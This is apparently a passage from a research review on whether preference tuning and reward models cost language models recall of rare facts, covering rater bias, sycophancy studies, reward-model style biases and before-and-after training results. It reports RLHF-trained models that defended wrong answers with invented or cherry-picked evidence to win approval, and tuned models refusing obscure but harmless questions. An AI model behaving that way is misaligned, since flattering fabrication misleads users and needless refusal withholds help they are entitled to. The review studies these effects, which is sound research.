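The biggest problem with applying this result to rare facts is that the regression averages log probability over all the tokens in an answer, so a single unlikely name hardly changes the average in a long one. Suppose two 200-token answers differ only in a name, and the true name is 20 times less likely than the famous one. The log probabilities differ by ln 20, or about 3, which is 0.015 per token. With a weight of 0.57, raters would pick the famous name 50.2% of the time. If the whole answer were three tokens long, they would pick it 64% of the time. If raters instead responded to the total log probability with the same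 weight, they would pick it 85% of the time at either length. The HelpSteer data can't show whether raters respond to the average or the total, because the pairs do not isolate single facts. Skobelev and colleagues cite the result as a reason why preference training reduces variety, and it is better evidence for that than for a loss of facts.

### Can raters tell which answer is true?

Typicality bias matters most when raters have little idea which answer is correct. Hosking and colleagues measured how much factual errors affect ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models, and another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals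 (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), probably because a refusal is obvious and a factual error takes work to find.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves as a reference. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. More assertive answers also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. Raters could therefore prefer a confident wrong answer about an obscure fact to one that admits uncertainty. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it included no questions about obscure facts.

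To study sycophancy, which here means telling users what they already believe, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. About half came from TruthfulQA and a podcast on health fads, and the rest came from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive defence of the misconception.

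The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the defence to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the defence 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users who held the false belief, so flattery cannot explain why they sometimes chose the defence, and they seem to have found the false argument convincing.

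These figures do not show how often preference data rewards falsehoods in practice. The researchers used a preference model to choose each persuasive reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, but did not select the corrections this way. The large difference between the bare and the explained correction also suggests that bare corrections do worse partly because they offer the reader little. A true but terse answer about an obscure fact could lose for the same reason.

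The preference model also chose false replies when truthful ones were available. For each misconception, the researchers sampled 4,096 replies from a model told to agree with the user and had the preference model choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a false reply about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, when none of the replies was truthful. The preference model therefore rejected an available truthful reply for about half of these misconceptions.

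The pull is weaker in ordinary preference data. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then fitted a model to predict raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. In that work, human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

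Some users of public voting sites may vote by length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, raises this as a caution but does not measure how often it happens.

### Familiarity inside the reward model

A reward model can favour familiar answers even if the raters do not, because developers build it from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data but started some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions favoured words about achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and friendship. The original language models' probabilities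 for those words differed in the same way. Some of a language model's preference for likely words therefore carries over into the rewards.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to such prompts. It found that the models tended to overvalue common tokens, though one ranked "felicity" and "sonder" among its best answers. Neither study used questions with a correct answer, so neither shows that a reward model would score a famous wrong name above an obscure right one.

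Studies of judge models, which are language models that compare answers in place of human raters, provide more direct evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured the perplexity of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers. Perplexity is low when a model can predict the text well. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers, and four of the first six did so more strongly than the human voters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. The preference held whether or not the judge had written the answer, so the researchers suggested that models favour their own writing because it is familiar.

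Two later studies found that familiarity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs even when all the outputs compared were highly predictable to them. The preference was clear on a coding test but only slight on a health test. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judgements between answers in different languages and found correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for about 9–16% of the variation in a judge's preferences.

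*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "familiar knowledge bias" for a judge's preference for common knowledge over the answer that fits the prompt. One prompt asks what someone means by "I just kept the ice there", which reverses the idiom "breaking the ice". A judge may prefer an answer that explains the usual idiom. The test has 12 pairs of answers of this kind, each shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly 96% of the time, while four existing reward models ranged from 33% to 92%. The scores can show that the error occurs, but there are too few pairs to show how common it is.

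Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object to calling this a bias. They argue that a judge that misreads the idiom lacks knowledge, whereas a biased judge reacts to something irrelevant to the task. Better knowledge would fix the first fault but might not fix the second. In both cases, though, the model being trained gets a higher reward for the familiar wrong answer.

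### Style biases and their bearing on truth

Researchers have measured reward models' preferences about style much more thoroughly than those about facts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the choices of four open reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

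The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, so the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of that data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The trained models favoured jargon much more strongly.

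Most of these preferences concern only style, because both versions of an answer make roughly the same claims. A preference for vagueness also concerns content. One specific answer in the study explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version lists general benefits such as better body composition. A reward model that prefers the vague version rewards leaving out facts. Training on that preference could make a model state fewer specific facts, including rare ones, without making it say anything false.

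Other tests found the opposite bias. Park and colleagues report that judges give extra credit to numbers, technical terms and citations, even in wrong answers. Such a judge would reward a made-up detail over an honest "I don't know". The preference for vague or precise-sounding answers seems to depend on the reward model and the comparison, so these results don't support the claim that reward models generally prefer commonplace answers.

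An attractive style can lead a reward model to prefer the worse answer. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already ranked, added an attractive feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, then counted how many of each model's correct choices became wrong. Across seven reward models, added length reversed 13–38% of correct choices, an assertive tone 6–28%, and a citation or other appeal to authority 4–12%.

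Some of those reversals are noise, because rewriting can also turn wrong choices into right ones. One of the two strongest reward models switched from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times across all the features tested, a difference small enough to be chance. The changes were much more lopsided for most of the other judges. The original rankings also reflect overall quality, so a reversed choice doesn't necessarily mean that the judge preferred a false statement.

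Reward models no longer all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics, where padding a correct solution leaves it correct. An older model rewarded the padding, but some leading ones penalised it. Judge models can still favour the longer answer when little else separates the two. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages. When people rated a pair as tied but the judge chose a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the judges' verdicts on which was more truthful stayed consistent in only 61.9% of comparisons.

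### Typical but wrong images

The clearest comparison of typical and correct answers comes from research on images. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) studied programs that score how well an image matches a written prompt. One prompt described an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, which is a more typical animal, but shows the branch incorrectly. Other pairs contrast unusual objects with typical ones, or people who depart from a social stereotype with people who fit it.

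The table gives the share of pairs in which each evaluator ranked the correct image higher. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from human preferences between images, so they are the closest equivalents to a text reward model. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches a text.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
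| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore scored much lower, so they were favouring the typical image rather than just missing the wrong detail. The theory predicts the same for the award question, where a judge that can't tell which name is right chooses the familiar one. GPT-5 and ImageReward scored close to 50% on most pairs, which is consistent with detecting the error about as often as being misled by the typical subject.

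The human result is harder to generalise to text. People mostly chose correctly despite the unusual animal, but they could count the branches in the picture, whereas a reader can't tell from a sentence alone who won the Rosenblatt Award. The study therefore suggests that automatic evaluators can have a strong bias that people don't share when they can see the evidence. It doesn't estimate how people choose when they can't check.

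### How well known the fact is

None of these rater and reward-model studies sorts its results by how well known the facts are. Sharma and colleagues come closest with their difficulty levels, but these are based on how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true, so a widely discussed myth and an obscure one can have the same difficulty. Their results therefore apply better to the Sahara question, where a popular belief is wrong, than to the award question, where most people have no belief.

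*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) shows that results can be broken down by the popularity of the subject. It uses a reward based on whether the names in an answer appear together in a body of text. Training with this reward raised accuracy on PopQA by an average of 12.3 percentage points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 points for the least popular quarter. The reward involves no human preferences, so the results are not evidence about whether raters favour familiar answers.

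A direct test of raters would use pairs of short answers that differ only in a name. The famous name would be wrong and the obscure one right in half the pairs, and the reverse in the other half. Raters who chose the famous name equally often in both halves would be going by familiarity alone, and any difference between the halves would show how much they knew. Scoring the same pairs with a reward model trained on those raters' choices would show whether its bias was weaker than theirs, stronger or the same.

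## Rare facts before and after tuning in released models

In their survey of long-tail knowledge, Badhe and colleagues write that RLHF imposes an "Alignment Tax" on such knowledge because developers fit the reward model to a small dataset dominated by common topics. In their account, the tuned model learns to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, or to answer in a generic style that omits rare details. They add that heavy instruction tuning can worsen calibration on rare facts and lead models to refuse obscure but harmless questions.

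The survey lists these effects under "knowledge loss", but they all concern a model's outputs and how confident they sound. A model could show all of them and still store the facts. The empirical findings the survey cites here concern calibration and refusals, and it gives no accuracy figures from before and after tuning. Other work is needed to establish whether tuning reduces accuracy and, if so, by how much.

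An early comparison found almost no effect on exam questions. For its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams to the model before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI left out free-response questions because the tuned model's ability to follow instructions would probably have raised its score.

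Open models show a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on OLMo 2, the scores of the three larger models changed by −2.4, +1.0 and +2.4 points from base model to finished assistant. The developers prompted the two versions differently, so changes this small mean little. Exams like MMLU also cover widely taught material and list the right answer among the options, so a model can do well on them and still fail to produce an obscure name when asked.

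### The instruction tax

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report a much larger loss on questions without answer options. They entered a shared task to extract facts from an open model of up to 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it or letting it look anything up. Each question names a subject and a relation, and the model must list every correct answer. The six relations are a place's area, a venue's seating capacity, a country's land neighbours, the stock exchanges that list a company, the city where a person died and the winners of an award. Nearly a fifth of the questions have no answer, for example because the person is still alive, and the model should return an empty list for these. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true figure.

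To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad ran a quick test they call a knowledge probe. They asked each model 100 questions about area in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers per question. "Voted accuracy" is the share of questions whose most frequent answer was right. The "ceiling" is the share with at least one right answer, so it resembles pass@k with k around ten. The base models completed sentences such as "The area of X is". The tuned models answered both in that form and in their normal chat format.

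| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

As a control, the tuned models also received the same unfinished sentence as the base models. If the chat format were preventing the tuned models from recalling the facts, their accuracy should have recovered with this prompt. Mistral Nemo gained three points, Gemma 2 27B stayed the same and both Gemma 3 models did slightly worse. The large Gemma 3 gaps therefore seem to come from the weights (the model's parameters), not the chat format.

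The eight-point gaps for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo are weak evidence on their own, because each score is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of three to five points. The Gemma 3 gaps of 29 and 35 points are much too large to be chance. All the voted scores are somewhat too high because Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best wording using the same 100 questions.

For the competition, they used the Gemma 3 27B base model. They showed it a few solved examples, drew 64 to 256 completions per question and kept the answers that recurred often enough. This system scored 0.684 out of 1 on the official test of 475 questions. The tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.568 through chat, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.296. The base model system beat the tuned model on all six relations, by 0.20 on area, 0.16 on seating capacity, 0.09 on stock exchanges and on city of death, 0.07 on awards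 and 0.01 on land borders.

Tuning does not account for the whole 0.116 gap, because the chat system also used different prompts and a different method of selecting answers. When Khalil and Mourad kept the procedure fixed and changed only the weights, the tuned version scored 0.085 lower for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral Nemo and no lower for Gemma 2 27B. This comparison may still favour the base models, since the researchers designed the procedure around one of them.

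The loss from turning a base model into an assistant varies from none to 0.085 across the pairs. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B come from the same company and are about the same size, so Khalil and Mourad attribute the difference between them to the particular tuning run. Their pairs include no intermediate checkpoints, so they can't tell which stage of tuning caused the loss.

They also can't show that accuracy falls most on rare facts, because the study does not sort questions by how well known their subjects are. Land borders are probably the best-known facts in the test, and they showed almost no loss. That fits the idea that tuning mainly harms recall of rare facts, but borders also differ from areas because a model can list a country's neighbours without recalling an exact figure.

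### Whether the tuned models forgot

Khalil and Mourad infer from the lower ceiling that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned". Later they make the weaker claim that facts the base model can produce become "extremely rare" in the tuned model's output. Eight to twelve samples are too few to distinguish a forgotten fact from one the model rarely produces.

Suppose a base model gives the right area 20% of the time and the same wrong figure the other 80%. The right area would appear at least once in ten samples 89% of the time. Sharpening with γ = 3 would lower the model's rate of right answers to 1.5%, and the chance of at least one in ten samples to 14%. The ceiling would fall sharply even though the model could still give the right area.

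Sharpening alone does not explain the voted scores, however, because it should usually leave the most frequent answer unchanged. The tuned Gemma 3 27B lost 29 points, so the most frequent answer went from right to wrong on at least 29 of the 100 questions. Random variation between samples could account for a few of these.

The exception for correct answers that can be worded in several ways also applies to numbers. For example, 530, 536 and 540 square kilometres may all fall within the 5% tolerance and split the probability between them. This splitting could produce the whole loss only if it happened on a large share of the questions.

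Tuning therefore probably changed which answer Gemma 3 ranked first. That doesn't prove the facts are gone, because a model can rank a wrong figure first and still store the right one. Calderon and colleagues' storage test would help. If the tuned Gemma could give a lake's correct area when completing a Wikipedia passage about it, the fact would still be stored. If only the base model could, forgetting would be the better explanation.

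### Scores after each stage

Checkpoints from open recipes show at which training stage scores change. The table gives scores as percentages for Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues), OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*) and Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues). DPO is the preference-training stage for all three models.

| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
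| Tülu 3 70B | PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | PopQA | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PopQA | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | PopQA | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | PopQA | 35.4 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
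| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SimpleQA with web search | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | SimpleQA with web search | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |

Across the eleven PopQA rows, DPO lowered the score five times, raised it five times and left it unchanged once. The largest drop was 2.3 points, for Tülu 3 70B, and the other four were at most 0.4. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeated PopQA runs of the same model have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, so the small drops are close to noise. The Tülu 3 70B drop is much larger than that noise, although a second training run might have given a different result.

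We can learn little about human raters from the Olmo 3 models' gains of about four to five points, because of how the developers made the preference pairs. For much of the data, they took the preferred answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B), without asking a judge which was better. Large models usually get more facts right, so these pairs may reward accurate answers more often than human choices do. The developers also trained the Instruct models on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated the answers, with truthfulness as one of its four criteria, and the PopQA scores barely changed.

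Reinforcement learning lowered Olmo 3's PopQA scores more than preference training did. All four Olmo 3 models lost between 1.0 and 6.6 points at this stage, and two ended below their SFT score. When the developers extended the 32B Think model's training from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score fell by another point, to 30.9%. Reinforcement learning changed the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 scores by at most 1.1 points. The Olmo 3 mixture added code and general chat, which has no single correct answer. The larger drops in Olmo 3 could come from the chat rewards, the longer training or something else.

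The table's comparison for the Olmo 3 Instruct models is also less direct than it appears. Their developers ran reinforcement learning from two different DPO checkpoints and kept the better result, judged partly by informal tests. The DPO score in the table may therefore not come from the checkpoint that the final model was trained from.

These tables begin after SFT, so they would not show any earlier loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* tests base models on other trivia questions and uses PopQA only for the tuned ones. The large loss Khalil and Mourad found in Gemma 3 could have happened entirely during SFT, and a similar loss at that stage in Olmo 3 would not appear in the table.

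The models could search the web when answering SimpleQA, so those rows don't measure recall. Without search tools, the finished Olmo 3 7B Instruct answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly. Nearly all of its 79.3% score with search comes from finding and reading pages, and the improvement after DPO probably reflects better use of the tools.

Preference training had a more consistent effect on questions where a popular belief is wrong. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DPO raised the scores of all six Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models for which the developers give stage results. The gains ranged from 4 to 12 points, and Tülu 3 70B rose from 55.7% to 67.9%. The scores should have fallen if raters' misconceptions had dominated the preference data. However, the judges in these recipes were mostly language models, which may recognise famous myths more reliably than hurried people do. Because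 TruthfulQA tests well-known myths, the gains are not evidence of better accuracy on obscure facts.

### Supported claims and refusals in Olmo 3

Short-answer tests don't measure how a model performs when it has to choose which facts to mention. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied SFT examples limited to facts the base model had already learned. As part of that study, they tested longer answers from the three public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They asked for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. They also asked about 500 people, places and other subjects from the WildHalu test, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Language models split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia or search results.

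| Test | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Refusals | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Biographies | Supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Biographies | Share of claims supported | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| WildHalu | Refusals | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| WildHalu | Supported claims | 6,939 | 7,566 | 7,235 |
| WildHalu | Share of claims supported | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

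After DPO, the model refused to write 40% of the biographies, up from 2%, so the survey's prediction that tuned models decline obscure questions holds for this model. Even so, the model made about 600 more supported claims in total. Based on the percentages, its unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200.

Completed biographies contained about 17 supported claims each after DPO, compared with about 9 after SFT, but this increase doesn't rule out a loss of rare details. The count gives a person's nationality the same weight as the title of a forgotten early book, so a model could gain common claims while losing unusual ones. The model may also have refused to write about the most obscure people and written more about the rest.

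Reinforcement learning then reduced the number of supported claims in the biographies by 370 and the number of unsupported ones by about 1,700. The model's PopQA score also fell at this stage. One explanation is that the model became less likely to make claims in which it had low confidence, including some correct ones, but the small rise in refusals cannot account for all of the change.

A model's results can depend on how a test scores refusals. Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, the average share of supported claims per answer, and their version gives a refusal full marks. The score for biographies rises from 34.7 to 66.3 after DPO. Without refusals, the averages are about 34 and 44, so refusals account for about two-thirds of the improvement. PopQA gives a refusal no marks, so a model that refuses more often after tuning could improve on FActScore and decline on PopQA.

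### Models trained to reason

Later training can also make facts easier to recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight instruct models with related versions trained to reason before answering. They used PopQA, a small set of questions about patent codes, and MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test on medical codes. One question is what procedure code 57.95 means, and the answer is replacement of a urinary catheter.

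When the researchers asked for a direct answer, the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.0% on PopQA and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.3%. On the medical codes, V3 scored 54.1% and R1 scored 77.8%. The reasoning models' advantage on PopQA ranged from 13 points for Qwen2.5-32B to almost nothing for DeepSeek-V3.1. Reasoning gave no advantage in Khalil and Mourad's probe, where the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B both scored 43% in their best form.

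Zhang and colleagues then prompted the instruct models to recall related information before answering. For a medical code, this meant working from the chapter to the range of codes to the procedure, and for PopQA, listing relevant people, places and relationships. DeepSeek-V3's PopQA score rose from 43.0% to 56.9%, which matched DeepSeek-R1's score with the same prompt. The prompt does not change the weights, so the extra correct answers came from facts already stored in the model or from better guesses based on them.

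The advantage of reasoning also depended on how many steps the recall required. In one test, the models had to find the closest category shared by two patent codes and name the categories on the way. DeepSeek-V3 recalled two-step paths more accurately than DeepSeek-R1 (0.865 against 0.725), but DeepSeek-R1 did better from four steps onwards. There were only 20 questions at each level, so the exact point at which DeepSeek-R1 overtakes DeepSeek-V3 is uncertain.

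Released models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the researchers also trained two Qwen3 instruct models. They used reinforcement learning on PopQA questions that the models had answered wrongly and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text corpus. They then tested the models on frequent facts that had different types of relation and that the models had failed to produce in three attempts. Accuracy on these facts rose from zero to 10.1% for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised it by less than one percentage point.

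The starting score was zero only because the researchers had selected questions that the models failed, and the models would have answered some of these correctly by luck on another attempt. The small gain after SFT suggests that luck explains little of the result. Repeatedly sampling new answers from the model during training seems to matter most. Another method that did this, but only imitated the correct samples, reached 9.6%. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve recall. They don't show that RLHF does so for rare facts, because they rewarded correctness rather than a rater's preference and the facts they recovered were common.

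Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal activations of a Qwen2.5-32B base model with those of its instruct version. The average similarity was 0.976 for statements of fact and 0.966 for questions, where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. They interpret this as evidence that tuning changes how a model processes a question more than how it represents the fact. The measure is coarse, since a small difference in activations could change which name the model gives.

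### Why the comparisons disagree

In the study's one accuracy comparison with a base model, the instruct version did better, the opposite of Khalil and Mourad's result. On the medical codes, the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 22.1% when asked for a direct answer, and the instruct version scored 37.9%. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the base model probably failed to answer in the required form on many questions. With the prompt that led the models through related codes, the base model scored 40.4% and the instruct version 46.9%.

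A base model continues text, so a direct question is an unfair test of what it knows. *KARLA* (2026), a study of systems that look up facts in a database, rewrote PopQA questions as unfinished sentences to avoid testing base models on their ability to follow instructions. But unfinished sentences can be an unfair test of an assistant, which was tuned on chat-formatted text. Khalil and Mourad addressed this by testing the tuned models in both formats, so their result is less likely to be an effect of the prompt.

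Few-shot examples, which are worked examples placed before the question, help a base model produce the right kind of answer, but they also influence the answer's content and formatting. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore gave base models three examples in two versions, one with the original lists and bold text and one without. If every example gives the area of a large country, the model may overestimate the area of a small lake, so Khalil and Mourad chose examples from across the range of sizes in their training data.

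Such details can change a score more than a whole training stage does. Lambert and colleagues give a PopQA score of 20.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives 28.4% for the same model. This 8.2-point difference is larger than any stage-to-stage change in the PopQA results above. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in their comparisons come from models failing to follow the format of the examples or making other repetitive errors. A tuned model can retain a fact but still be marked wrong because it writes a paragraph where the test expects a name.

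Refusals cause another error of this kind. If a model starts refusing 20% of the questions and would have answered 15% of those correctly, its PopQA score falls by three points, which is more than any loss from DPO in the table. Researchers could distinguish refusals from forgetting by counting refusals and wrong answers separately, or by telling models to guess, as Epoch AI now does on SimpleQA Verified.

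The largest losses are the hardest to explain because the training recipes are undisclosed. The Gemma 3 results show a clear difference between two released models, but outsiders can't inspect the data or rerun the training stages that produced it. Open recipes allow closer study but have a selection problem. Lambert and colleagues used PopQA and TruthfulQA, among other tests, while developing Tülu 3, and the OLMo 2 team used the same tests. Developers were less likely to release a model trained on a mixture that badly lowered either score, so the small changes in these models may partly reflect which versions they chose to keep.

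## Training experiments that vary the reward or the data

Training experiments avoid this selection problem. Researchers start several runs from the same checkpoint, vary one thing between them, such as the reward or the choice of examples, and test every run on the same questions. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. Comparing Gemma 3 with its base model can't isolate the cause of a difference, because many parts of the training changed at once. But most of these experiments use small models and train them briefly on a single kind of task, so the size of an effect may not carry over to a commercial assistant.

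### Rewarding correct answers

The most direct comparison of training methods is *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three instruct models to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase, without reasoning first. The questions came from PopQA, SimpleQA, TriviaQA (a large collection of trivia questions) and Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google). The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so memorising training answers could not raise a model's score.

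The study compared four methods. SFT trained the model to imitate the correct answer. Rejection fine-tuning sampled five answers from the current model, trained it on a correct one if there was any, and repeated the process with the updated model. DPO used the correct answer as the preferred one and the model's most common wrong answer as the rejected one. RLVR sampled five answers per question and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 92% of a sample of 200 answers, and it never accepted an answer they rejected.

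The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SimpleQA | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
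| Qwen2.5 7B | SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

RLVR gave the best PopQA score for every model, but SFT came close and almost equalled it for Qwen. The two methods differed far more on Natural Questions, where RLVR raised Llama's accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4% and SFT lowered it slightly to 29.5%. PopQA's fixed templates may explain why SFT did well there. A model trained on thousands of questions about occupations can learn which occupations are common answers, and the researchers removed repeated facts but not repeated answers. Some of the PopQA gain from either method could therefore come from better guessing.

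No method helped on SimpleQA. Llama's fall from 5.4% to 4.7% is about 15 of 2,192 questions, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to sparse rewards. The algorithm learns only from differences between attempts at the same question, and a model that is right less than 5% of the time usually fails all five attempts. RLVR did improve recall on a different test with many obscure subjects, but it needed some correct answers to begin with.

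An answer key chose every preferred answer for DPO, so the labels contained none of the errors human raters make, and the DPO column doesn't show what happens when models learn from human preferences. The small gains on PopQA, of 0.2 to 1.0 points, suggest that correct labels on a fixed set of pairs are not enough to improve recall much. That conclusion is uncertain because the training curves for Natural Questions show that DPO hardly improved accuracy even on its own training questions. The run may have been too weak to have much effect on the model.

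All three models had been tuned as assistants before the experiment. Earlier preference training may have suppressed some of the facts that RLVR recovered, while others may always have been hard to recall. Repeating the experiment from the base models would help distinguish these cases.

### From the low-probability tail to the first answer

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues took the Natural Questions test items that each model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding before RLVR. They sampled 128 answers to each item from the pre-RLVR model and counted the correct ones. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, and about 84% of the time when 65 or more were. Greedy decoding can miss an answer that appears in most samples, for example when several wordings share its probability. Even when none of the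 128 samples was correct, the trained model got 6–13% of the questions right.

The model had received no reward for these test questions, so training on some facts had improved its recall of others. The result for the last group doesn't mean that RLVR taught new facts, because an answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of never appearing in 128 samples. Some of those successes may also be lucky guesses.

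Pass@k results are similar. After RLVR, the model found right answers to about as many questions with one or two samples as it had with 16 or 32 before. At 256 samples, the gap between the original and trained models had mostly closed, so the original model could already produce most of these answers, but only rarely.

Sharpening can't explain this, because it keeps answers in the same order of probability. If the right answers had already been the most probable, taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model should have found them, but that scored only slightly better than greedy decoding. RLVR must therefore have made right answers more probable than wrong ones that used to outrank them. The theory predicts the reverse when raters can't recognise that a rare fact is true.

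The researchers then tested which training questions contributed most to the gain. For about 18% of the questions, none of the original model's 128 samples was correct. Training on these questions alone produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, averaged over TriviaQA and Natural Questions. An equally large set of questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70% of the gain, and a set with 65 or more produced 31%. These percentages come from separate runs, so they don't add up to 100%.

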